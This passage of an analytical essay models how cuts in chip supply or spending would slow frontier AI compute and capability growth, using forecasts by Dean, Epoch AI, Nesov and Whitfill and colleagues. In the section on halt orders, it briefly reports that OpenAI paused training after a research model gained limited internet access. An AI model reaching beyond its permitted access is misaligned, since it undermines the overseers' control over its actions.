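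The illustration assumes that the world total keeps tripling. If investment were cut, the two developers would run out of room to raise their share much sooner, because the same growth in their compute would take up more of a smaller total. The next table shows the share they would need to keep quadrupling their compute under the stock paths from the earlier worked example.

| World's installed compute | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
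|---|---|---|---|
| Triples every year | 27% | 36% | 47% |
| Grows 2.5 times a year | 32% | 51% | 82% |
| Spending flat, one-year lag | 32% | 72% | Impossible |
| Spending flat, no lag | 45% | Impossible | Impossible |

If spending went flat today and chips took a year to arrive, the two developers could in principle maintain their old growth rate for a little over two years. In practice they would fall behind sooner, because cloud customers hold much of the remaining compute under long-term contracts. Meta would also want a very high price for the chips that run its recommendation systems, which support an advertising business with sales of more than $200 billion a year.

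If the two developers instead doubled their share to 40% over two years, again with flat spending and a one-year lag, the stock would grow to about 4.5 times its starting size. Their own compute would grow to about 8.9 times its starting size, roughly tripling each year, so the freeze would seem to have little effect on frontier AI. If their share then stopped rising, their compute growth would drop abruptly to 57% in the third year, in line with the stock.

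If the world's stock of compute stopped growing, two developers could still double their compute by raising their share of it from 20% to 40%. They could do this only once, and only by outbidding or buying out other users. Anthropic increased its share this way on a small scale when it rented Colossus 1 from a competitor.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), written for the scenario AI 2027, projects that the leading developer's compute will grow by a factor of 3.4 a year through 2027. Growth in the world's stock of AI compute contributes a factor of 2.25, and the developer's rising share of that stock contributes 1.5. If its share stayed constant, the developer's annual growth would drop from about 240% to 125%, even if the world's factories and builders delivered everything on time.

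Dean also expected the same five developers to use about 65% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027. Taking over the rest would then increase their compute by at most 54%. One developer could still take compute from the other four, but that would not increase the five developers' combined total.

Once frontier developers can no longer take a larger share of the industry's compute, they can keep quadrupling their own each year only if the whole industry does the same. Epoch AI calculates that annual capex would have to more than double each year, even after allowing for better chips. With price-performance rising by 30% a year, capex would have to triple. If the industry spent $1 trillion in 2027, it would need to spend about $9 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically. Frontier developers' compute growth will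 therefore probably slow around the end of the decade even if nobody cuts investment, and a cut would make it slow sooner.

### How developers divide their compute

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and R&D, which includes experiments and training runs. In 2024, R&D had the larger share.

Anthropic spends a larger share of its compute budget on research. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and that it estimated less than a third of that went on serving customers. These are shares of cost rather than of chips, so the split in compute would be different if Anthropic serves customers on cheaper or older hardware.

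Neither company publishes how much of its compute goes to final training runs. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, and it sees the same pattern at other developers. Dean instead assumed that 40% of OpenAI's compute that year went to training runs, 20% to generating training data and only 4% to experiments. The two may differ partly because a large trial run could count as either training or an experiment. Epoch AI's estimate deserves more weight because Dean calls the breakdown a best guess.

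Meta's disclosures also suggest that final runs have used a small part of the available chips. The company trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s in 2024. By the end of that year, it had built a cluster of 100,000 and owned about 800,000 H100e in total. The largest run it disclosed in 2025, for a model it never released, used 32,000 H100s, or about 4% of that total. Meta may have had larger runs that it did not disclose, and it has since bought far more chips.

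If a final training run uses a tenth of a developer's compute, the developer can double the run's compute without new chips by giving it a fifth. That leaves room for fewer experiments, which researchers use to find better algorithms and decide what is worth training. A developer could therefore keep its largest training runs growing for a year or two after its compute supply stopped growing, but the research behind later models would suffer.

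### When customers come before research

A developer short of cash has a reason to move chips from research to serving paying customers. This takes weeks or months, while getting new chips takes half a year or more. Training would then shrink while the world's installed compute was still growing.

OpenAI showed how quickly this can happen when users rushed to try its new image generator in March 2025. According to UncoverAlpha's *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*, chief executive Sam Altman said the company had to do "a lot of unnatural things", including borrowing compute from its research division. OpenAI was short of chips at the time, not money, so the episode is evidence of how quickly a developer can move compute, but not of what it would do in a credit squeeze.

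Anthropic is well placed to make such a move. Forlini reports that the company spent years building software that assigns work to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips across several clouds. If 30 of every 100 chips serve customers and 70 are used for research, doubling the number that serve customers to 60 leaves 40 for research, which cuts research compute by 43%.

Anthropic would also have a strong financial incentive to use more of its chips to serve customers. In the second quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute. If a third of that compute served customers, each dollar spent on serving them brought in more than $6 of revenue. Each additional chip serving customers would earn less than the average one. But Anthropic has promised to pay for most of its chips however it uses them, so selling more of their output may be the fastest way to raise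 cash.

This works only if customers want more than the developer can supply. If lenders cut back first, demand may stay strong, and research would lose chips. If customers cut back first, some of the chips that served them become idle, so the developer has no reason to take more from research. It could even train larger models for a while, if it could still pay the rent. Training is therefore most likely to shrink early when credit becomes scarce during a shortage of compute. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts described a situation close to this for neoclouds in December.

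Competition limits how much a developer would cut training. Customers can switch to a rival with a better model, so a developer that stopped training would soon put its revenue at risk. It would probably cut experiments with long-term benefits first and protect the training run for its next product.

Developers also don't control some of the chips that run their models. Microsoft serves OpenAI's models to its own customers, and the compute it used for this in 2025 may have been up to a quarter as large as OpenAI's own fleet, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI probably can't move those chips into research when demand weakens.

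### From the start of a run to a released model

A large training run takes months, and a developer sets aside the chips before it begins. Dean estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 trained for about three months in 2022. For a larger run in 2024, Dean assumed 100,000 H100s working for four months, and the fictional models in AI 2027 train for about four to eleven months. A cut in chip orders does not affect a run already in progress, though a developer desperate for cash could still interrupt it. Training software saves its progress regularly, so an interrupted run can resume later.

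Developers can also make up for a shortage of chips by training for longer. A run that lasts eight months instead of four does twice as much computation on the same hardware. While compute quadruples every year, developers often do better to wait for more chips and start later, because a model that trains for too long is out of date when it is finished. If the supply of chips stalled, they would lose less by training for longer. Longer runs would soften the first year or so of a slowdown, but developers can't keep doubling the length of a run.

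The chips in a run also have to exchange results constantly, so their location matters. Dean argued that OpenAI could not have trained on much more than 100,000 H100s in 2024, although it had several times as many, because it rented them from at least three companies at sites without fast enough links between them. Google, however, had already trained its largest Gemini model of 2023 across several data centres, and the limit has loosened since 2024. In November 2025, Microsoft announced a dedicated network joining its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta.

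Changes in training methods also make it easier to split training across sites. Dean expected post-training, the stage that teaches a finished base model to reason and carry out tasks, to grow from 40% of training compute in 2024 to 60% in 2026. Much of post-training consists of generating answers and grading them, which separate sites can do with less traffic between them.

Large sites still give a developer an advantage, and a handful of them will limit the size of the largest training runs. Fairwater Wisconsin alone should hold 4.5 million H100e in May 2028, about 2.6 times all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If Microsoft finished that site but dropped a small neocloud's order elsewhere, the cut would barely affect frontier training. Losing chips at Fairwater would affect it far more than losing the same number across a hundred small data centres.

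After training, developers still have to test and refine the model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. It presented its o3 reasoning model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Competition may have shortened these delays since, and tests that find a dangerous ability can lengthen them.

Suppose companies cut chip orders in January 2027, and fewer chips start to enter service that autumn. A six-month training run that begins in October ends in April 2028. After three months of testing, the first affected model comes out in July 2028, a year and a half after the cut. If a developer instead moves research chips to customers in February 2027 and immediately starts a smaller run, the effect reaches users in November 2027. Both estimates could easily be off by several months, and a developer that gained share or gave the run more of its chips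 could hide the effect for longer.

### An order to stop using the chips

These delays don't apply to an order to stop training. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company kept its chips throughout the pause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

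The pause lasted 11 days, about 6% of a six-month run. If OpenAI's compute was quadrupling every year, it grew by about 4% during the pause. OpenAI could make up most of the lost work by adding the new chips to the run or by training a few days longer.

A supply cut is slow to take effect and slow to reverse, whereas a pause in frontier training can end as quickly as it began. If the whole industry paused for a year but kept buying chips at the current pace, developers would resume training with 2.5 times as much installed compute as when they stopped, and their first runs could be far larger than the ones they had halted. In the meantime they could use the chips to serve customers, which would help pay for them. If investors expected the pause to last, however, they would probably stop funding new data centres, and the pause would also cause a supply cut.

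## Forecasts of when compute slows and what that does to AI progress

Besides the limit on developers' share of the world's chips, forecasters have given other reasons to expect growth in AI compute to slow by about 2030, even without a cut in investment. If a cut came at about the same time, outsiders would struggle to distinguish its effect from the expected slowdown.

### Longer waits for bigger steps

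Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute growth would slow because bigger projects take longer. Nobody knows how much a model trained with a thousand times more compute would earn, so Edelman and Ho expect investors to move in steps. Investors might pay for a tenfold increase, then check the new model's revenue before deciding on the next one. A developer can rent a few thousand chips within days, but larger increases need new data centres, then power plants and eventually chip factories. Edelman and Ho's best guess is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning a project and releasing the model.

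OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. If that trend continued, it would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Edelman and Ho expect the longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

A five-year delay looks too long. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes a little under two tenfold steps, so adding one year to the first step and two to the second would delay the cluster by less than three years. In their caveats, Edelman and Ho also refer to eight months per tenfold step rather than a year, and call four months plausible. If the five-year delay shrinks in proportion, the cluster would arrive in about 2033 with eight months per step, or 2032 with four.

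Building times since then fit the rule fairly well. SpaceXAI built its first Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. Colossus 2 took 16 months to reach 1 GW, when it probably held about 0.8 million H100e. Roughly eight times as much compute took the company a year longer. But the first part of Colossus 2 was running after eight months, so its investors could see some results before the whole site was ready.

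Investors have been less patient than Edelman and Ho expected. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments grew almost fivefold in the first half of 2026, while it was still waiting for much of the capacity it had already signed for. OpenAI expects to spend about three times as much on compute this year as in 2025, so its growth has sped up. It is still early to judge the forecast that growth will slow gradually. Edelman and Ho also expected training runs to keep growing five times a year for another year or two, as developers used a larger share of their chips for training runs.

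Longer lead times would also delay the effect of a cut, because more compute would already be on its way.

### When budgets stop growing

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, looked instead at the cost of one frontier training system. The next table gives his 2025 figures. The last column is the number of arithmetic operations a training run of about three and a half months could perform.

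| Year | Training system | Cost (billion dollars) | Operations in one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | – | 2 × 10^25 |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 4 to 5 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips | 22 to 28 | 4 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | If the trend continues | 140 | 5 × 10^28 |
| 2030 | If the trend continues | 770 | – |

Between 2022 and 2026 the processing rate of these systems rises about 160-fold, or 3.55 times a year, mostly because budgets grow. Nesov thought a developer might just manage to spend $140 billion in 2028, but could not spend $770 billion in 2030 unless AI had become an enormous commercial success by then. Once budgets stop growing, around 2029, growth comes only from better price-performance and falls to 1.4 times a year. The processing rate rises about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and at the slower rate of growth the next 2,000-fold increase would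 take 22 years.

Nesov estimates that falling profit margins on chips would save only about 2.8 of those 22 years, even if margins disappeared entirely. If budgets also kept growing by 10% a year, the second 2,000-fold increase would come around 2045 instead of 2050. But price-performance could improve more slowly than expected, because chip designers fund research from chip sales, which would have stopped growing.

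The drop to 1.4 applies to each newly bought system. A developer's total compute would slow more gradually. Similarly, the installed stock in the earlier example still grows by 78% in the first year of flat spending.

The 2026 machine in Nesov's table now exists. The eight buildings at Oracle's Abilene campus have enough power for at least 400,000 chips at 2 kilowatts per chip. According to Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's database of models, the largest estimated training run is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations. That is less than a quarter of Nesov's figure for 2026. But OpenAI released the model in September, before Abilene was complete, and a run on the whole campus would produce a model in 2027. About half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest, have no estimate, so there may already be larger runs.

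The 2028 system looks harder to build on time. It would need about 15 million H100e, but the largest single sites due that year should hold about 4.5 million, so a developer would have to train across three or more of them. Money looks like less of an obstacle than it did in 2025. Anthropic expects to pay an average of $117 billion a year for its contracts between late 2027 and 2030, although that covers serving customers as well as training. But a $770 billion system in 2030 would cost half of what TrendForce expects nine of the largest cloud companies to spend in all of 2027.

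The timing depends a lot on revenue. Nesov thought AI companies might each settle at around $100 billion of revenue a year if models didn't get much better. Anthropic was already at about two thirds of that rate in the third quarter of 2026. If revenue keeps multiplying, budgets will reach their limit later than 2029.

### The AI 2027 forecast against the record

Dean's forecast for AI 2027, published in April 2025, is based on chip production rather than spending. Dean assumed that each year chip makers would produce 1.65 times as much AI chip area as the year before, and that each unit of area would do 1.35 times as much work. The world's AI compute would then grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year, reaching 100 million H100e at the end of 2027.

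| | AI 2027 forecast | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| New H100e in 2025 | 11 million | 13 million |
| Total by the end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
| New H100e in 2026 | 25 million | 33 million if sales grow 2.5 times |
| Total by the end of 2026 | 40 million | Over 50 million if sales grow 2.5 times |
| Spending in 2026 | $600 billion | $957 billion |

The later compute figures come from Epoch AI's sales estimates, and the spending figure comes from TrendForce. Compute is running ahead of the forecast, mainly because companies have spent much more than expected. Spending per new H100e in 2026 works out to $24,000 using Dean's numbers and about $29,000 using the later figures. The comparison is rough because TrendForce's total includes ordinary cloud equipment and leaves out smaller buyers, but an increase is consistent with the rise in memory prices. Dean had expected memory and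 packaging to be the main limits on chip production until the end of 2027.

After that, Dean expected wafer supply to become the limit. AI chips used at most 3% of the capacity of TSMC's two most advanced families of production lines in 2023 but could use as much as 40% by 2027, and that capacity was growing by only about 15% a year. Growth in chip area would then drop from 1.65 to about 1.25 times a year. If chips kept improving at the same pace, the compute added each year would grow about 1.7 times annually instead of 2.2. Since chip sales have exceeded the forecast, the industry may reach this limit sooner than Dean expected.

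If factories hold back growth in 2028, a modest cut in spending that year might do little more than shorten the queue for chips.

### A model of compute and capability

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is the most developed attempt to estimate how much a slowdown in compute growth would reduce the pace of AI progress. It measures progress by the time horizon, a statistic from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI agents and finds the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. From 2019 to 2025, that length doubled about every seven months.

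The model has two assumptions. One is that the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by an algorithmic factor A:

Y = F(A × C)

The other is that researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, so that progress depends on experimental compute E:

Rate of change of A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A larger λ means that extra experiments help more. A larger β means that good ideas get harder to find more quickly as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. That rate can hold steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so over time:

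Growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Growth rates here are logarithmic, which means that doubling twice in a year counts as twice the growth of doubling once. If γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%, then:

Growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Finally, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments each keep a constant share of R&D compute. C and E then grow at the same rate as the total, and:

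Growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

OpenAI's R&D compute and its time horizon (the length of tasks its AI can do) both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, so the ratio of their growth rates was roughly constant too. If that ratio stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and take λ/β to be about 0.95. With those values, doubling R&D compute multiplies the time horizon by about 1.85.

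Two steady trends cannot show that one causes the other, because almost anything that grew exponentially in those years would fit as well. Whitfill and colleagues therefore tested part of the theory separately. If the theory is right, γ should be the same for every algorithm, so AI models built in the same way but with different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line on a log-log plot. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 each come in several sizes with nearly identical training methods.

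The points fall close to a line, and its slope is similar for both families. A single slope explains 91% of the variation within the groups, or 95% after correcting for models trained on more or less data than was ideal for their size. The test covers about four orders of magnitude of compute. Its weaknesses are that it includes only two families, the team inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattens slightly at the top. Whitfill and colleagues do not treat the test as decisive.

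### What slower compute would delay

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information had reported. In that scenario, compute follows its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI would first complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than on the old trend.

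Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. Suppose task length doubles every seven months for two years and then every fourteen months. A milestone three doublings away comes before the slowdown and isn't delayed, while one nine doublings away comes more than three years late. If the line does flatten at the top, the delays get much longer. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

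The same rule can be used to estimate how much the cuts in the earlier worked example would slow AI progress. OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so time horizon should double about as often as compute does. The next table assumes that a developer keeps the same share of the world's compute and divides it between research and customers in the same proportions.

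| Annual growth in compute | Source of the figure | Task length doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | Seven-month trend to 2025 | 7 months |
| 2.5 times | World additions and stock today | 9 months |
| 78% | First year of flat spending, no lag | 14 months |
| 57% | Second year | 18 months |
| 47% | Third year | 22 months |
| 30% | Better chips only | 32 months |

Even a long freeze in spending would therefore slow progress to about a quarter of its old pace rather than stop it.

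These task lengths do not measure working time saved. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based horizons with figures OpenAI published about its own internal work and finds that the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times longer at 80% reliability. At that ratio, an AI that could do a month-long benchmark task could do a real research task of about five hours. The gap affects what a milestone means more than it affects the link between compute and growth, although Naam also finds that the gap is widening.

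### The trend has already changed

The model relies on constant growth, but the time horizon has since grown faster. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or tenfold growth a year. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reported a doubling time of three to four months in April.

Other measures mostly agree. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, argues that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed once, in 2024, and Anthropic's once, in late 2025. That pattern would fit the two companies adopting reasoning training at different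 times better than it would fit AI taking over research.

Reasoning training needs a lot of compute, so faster progress doesn't mean that compute matters less. On the old trend, AI would manage month-long tasks in 2029, a little over three years after the paper appeared. If progress were twice as fast, it would manage them in 2027, before the projected slowdown, which would then delay only later milestones.

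### Delays the model leaves out

In the model, changes in compute affect capability immediately. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that developers need time to obtain chips, improve algorithms and train models. The simplest correction is to delay the whole effect. If the first affected model comes out a year and a half after a cut in chip orders, task length stays on its old path until then.

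Algorithmic progress would also take time to slow, because researchers can keep experimenting on the chips they already have. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that progress adjusts to a new rate of compute growth with a half-life of months, but the half-life is longer when compute grows slowly. Suppose λ is 1 and experimental compute has been growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, then stops growing. Algorithms would stop improving under the proportional rule, but under the full equation they would still improve by a factor of 2.1 in the first year and 4.2 over three years, compared with about 30 over three years on the old trend. Task length would nearly double over those three years with no new chips.

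### If AI does more of the research

The model's most debatable assumption is that only compute limits research. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers as a second input. Using earlier estimates for OpenAI and staff growth of 1.6 times a year, they find that halving compute growth slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

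AI agents could increase the supply of research labour much faster than a company could by hiring. In the appendix's equation, with compute growth halved from 3.3 times a year, research labour growing threefold each year would reduce the slowdown to about 20%. Labour would have to grow about 5.5-fold every year to cancel the slowdown. This version of the model may overstate how much labour helps, because it assumes extra researchers can replace missing experiments without limit.

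Public evidence on how much AI speeds up research is limited. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain about how to interpret that evidence.

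### Where better algorithms come from

Whitfill and colleagues' figures imply that algorithms become about 3.5 times more efficient each year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37. Patel and Han (2026) measured a lower rate directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models using public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better model design made it 3.7 times more efficient. Combined, these gains made training 44 times more efficient, which is a factor of about 1.9 per year.

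The experiment covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Its largest runs used about a hundred-millionth of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra. Patel and Han also think the main value of better model design was to make much larger runs possible, which a test at a fixed small size can't measure.

That matters in a cut because a method that lets developers use ten times as many chips does little for a company that can't get them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses a related point, that many improvements save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. If training runs stopped growing, algorithmic progress would lose some of the benefit it now gets from scale, and the slowdown would be worse than in Whitfill and colleagues' model. Davidson thinks the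 effect is probably small, given how often companies are likely to measure their progress.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published data that some readers took as a sign that progress was breaking free of the old trends. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The model assigns a probability to each correct next token (a word or part of one), and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms:

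Loss = −average of ln(probability of the correct token)

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. The probability that a model typically assigns to the right token rose by about 2% a year at the old rate and rises by about 17% a year at the new one.

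This doesn't show that OpenAI now needs less compute. In standard scaling laws, the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power of effective compute, so:

Yearly fall in loss = constant × removable loss × growth of effective compute

Because the removable loss gets smaller over time, a fall seven times faster needs effective compute for pretraining to grow at least seven times faster in logarithmic terms. If effective compute had been growing by 50% a year, it would now have to grow about 17-fold a year, far more than new chips could provide. If it had been growing by only 20%, it would have to grow about 3.6-fold, which new chips alone could provide. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute behind these points, so nobody outside the company can tell which growth rate is closer to the truth.

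The earlier rate was probably unusually low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem in early 2026 and applied two years of research and spare compute at once. If so, the loss fell quickly because OpenAI was catching up, and the decline should slow again once the backlog is gone. A developer with such a backlog could also keep improving its models for some months after its supply of chips stopped growing.

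Part of the break may come from the measurement. Mowshowitz notes that it may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, and that the test sample is small. He also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though he doubts that it is. The faster line also covers less than a year.

Loss also misses much of what compute does. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in December and stressed that loss doesn't depend on that stage. In 2026, capability may not have followed a change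 in loss. An AI-written article, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), reports that loss has broken its trend but two capability indices have not. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use longer answers.

Algorithms would have to improve very quickly to make up for a long freeze in chip spending. If compute grows 3.3 times a year and algorithms improve 3.5 times, effective compute grows almost twelvefold. If compute grew by only 30% a year, algorithms would have to improve about ninefold a year to match that. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis. If the newest models had much lower losses than older ones trained with the same compute, algorithms or data would explain the break, and a chip shortage would slow AI progress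 less than Whitfill and colleagues predict. If all the models fell on one curve, the break would be due to OpenAI using more compute, and a cut would slow progress about as much as before.
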